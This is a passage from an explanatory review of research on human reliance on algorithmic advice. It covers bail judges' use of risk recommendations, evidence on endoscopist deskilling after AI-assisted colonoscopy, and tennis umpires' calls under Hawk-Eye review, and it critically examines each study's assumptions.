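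A harder problem is that judges may care about things other than misconduct, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the omitted payoff problem. A judge who releases a risky defendant because she has small children at home will look like a poor predictor. The law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but they may still consider other things. The result was almost the same when the researchers weighted each offence by its cost to society. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe a study by Rambachan that uses different bail data and makes weaker assumptions about judges' goals. It estimates that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Because that is a minimum, it does not contradict the 90%, but it shows how much the larger figure depends on its assumptions.

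### A rule change that added only a recommendation

Judges may also follow advice for reasons unrelated to whether they believe it. Kentucky judges already saw defendants' risk scores, and in June 2011 they also began to receive recommendations, but only for cases with scores below a cut-off. The risk predictions did not change, as McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases.

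Since the judges had learned nothing new about the defendants, the recommendation probably worked by reducing the blame they risked for being lenient. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge can point out that the algorithm had recommended release. People may therefore accept some AI advice to protect themselves from blame.

Albright's design assumes that only the recommendations changed in June 2011 for cases below the cut-off but not for those above it. A simultaneous instruction to treat low-risk defendants more leniently would invalidate the design.

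### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The studies of courts and the hotline measure how people respond to advice they are given. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to people's own skill once they get used to having AI. This matters for oversight because an endoscopist who works with AI still has to find the growths the AI misses.

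Four Polish centres began using AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. As part of a separate trial, the AI was on for some days and off for others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. They measured the share that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

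| | Before AI | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Found an adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

The study assumes that the rate would have stayed the same if the centres had not introduced AI. But Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the spare capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, argues that the extra work may have made doctors more tired or given them less time.

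The patients also changed. More were men, which should have raised the detection rate, but they were somewhat younger, which should have lowered it. The researchers could adjust for both, but not properly for why patients had come, because the reason was unknown for more than a third of them. Patients from a waiting list may have had fewer adenomas.

The column for colonoscopies with AI supports these objections, because endoscopists found adenomas less often with AI than they had without it a few months earlier. If busier schedules or different patients had lowered detection by 6 points in all colonoscopies, and AI had then added about 3 points, the table would show the same figures even if endoscopists had lost no skill.

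The fall was also concentrated in a few people. The five women endoscopists accounted for about two-thirds of it, with their rate dropping from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. Rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, which would happen if those starting rates had been high partly by luck.

Some readers accepted the finding but were less alarmed by it. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that endoscopists with AI may shift their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the job, such as inspecting the whole lining of the bowel. They recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with it switched off. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as a way to generate hypotheses,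 not a definitive result.

Comparing the Polish centres with others that had also lost the screening programme but had no AI would have distinguished between the two explanations. Without that comparison, the study is weak evidence that AI reduced endoscopists' skill.

### Later evidence from Norway

The closest later test found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often each endoscopist found a growth of at least 5 mm.

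| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with over 1,000 colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced group, the odds of finding a growth were 7% lower after the AI was removed than before it was introduced, with an interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. That range excludes a fall as large as the Polish one.

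This is not a straightforward replication, however, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. A loss of vigilance might disappear once people know they will no longer have the AI. Experienced Norwegian endoscopists also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it.

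The Norwegian design assumes that endoscopists' skill would otherwise have stayed the same, which is doubtful for the less experienced group. Their last phase came on average 17 months after their first, so gains from ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same objection to a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI also held up.

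### Tennis umpires under electronic review

From 2006, professional tennis players could challenge an official's call that a ball had landed in or out, and a camera system called Hawk-Eye would check the call by showing where the ball had landed. If the call was wrong, the umpire had to reverse it in front of the crowd.

*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares officials' first calls in 109 men's matches without Hawk-Eye review and 589 with it. At some tournaments, Hawk-Eye was already recording where balls landed before players could challenge calls, so the researchers could check every call in both periods against measurements with an average error of under 4 mm.

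Machine review changed the kind of mistakes officials made. The share of balls wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points among those that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, while the share wrongly called out fell by 4.1 points among those that landed up to 20 mm inside it. The overall error rate within 100 mm of the line fell by 1.1 points, which could be due to chance. There was no sign that officials had become careless by relying on the machine to correct them.

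Officials seem to have avoided wrong "out" calls, probably because these are more awkward to correct than wrong "in" calls. A wrong "out" call stops the rally, so after reversing it the umpire has to decide whether to replay the point or award it, and players may dispute the decision. Reversing a wrong "in" call usually settles the point.

Tournaments did not adopt review at random, so the comparison assumes that officials would otherwise have made similar calls in both sets of matches. This assumption would be wrong if training had improved when the cameras arrived, but a senior tennis official told the researchers that training had not changed much. The researchers also found the shift in errors when they compared only tournaments they had observed both with and without review, although that estimate was less precise.

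People who oversee AI may respond to scrutiny in the same way. A judge's mistake is visible to everyone if they override an algorithm to release someone who then commits a crime, but not if they detain someone who would have behaved well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that, just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges returned to their usual decisions soon after the vote.
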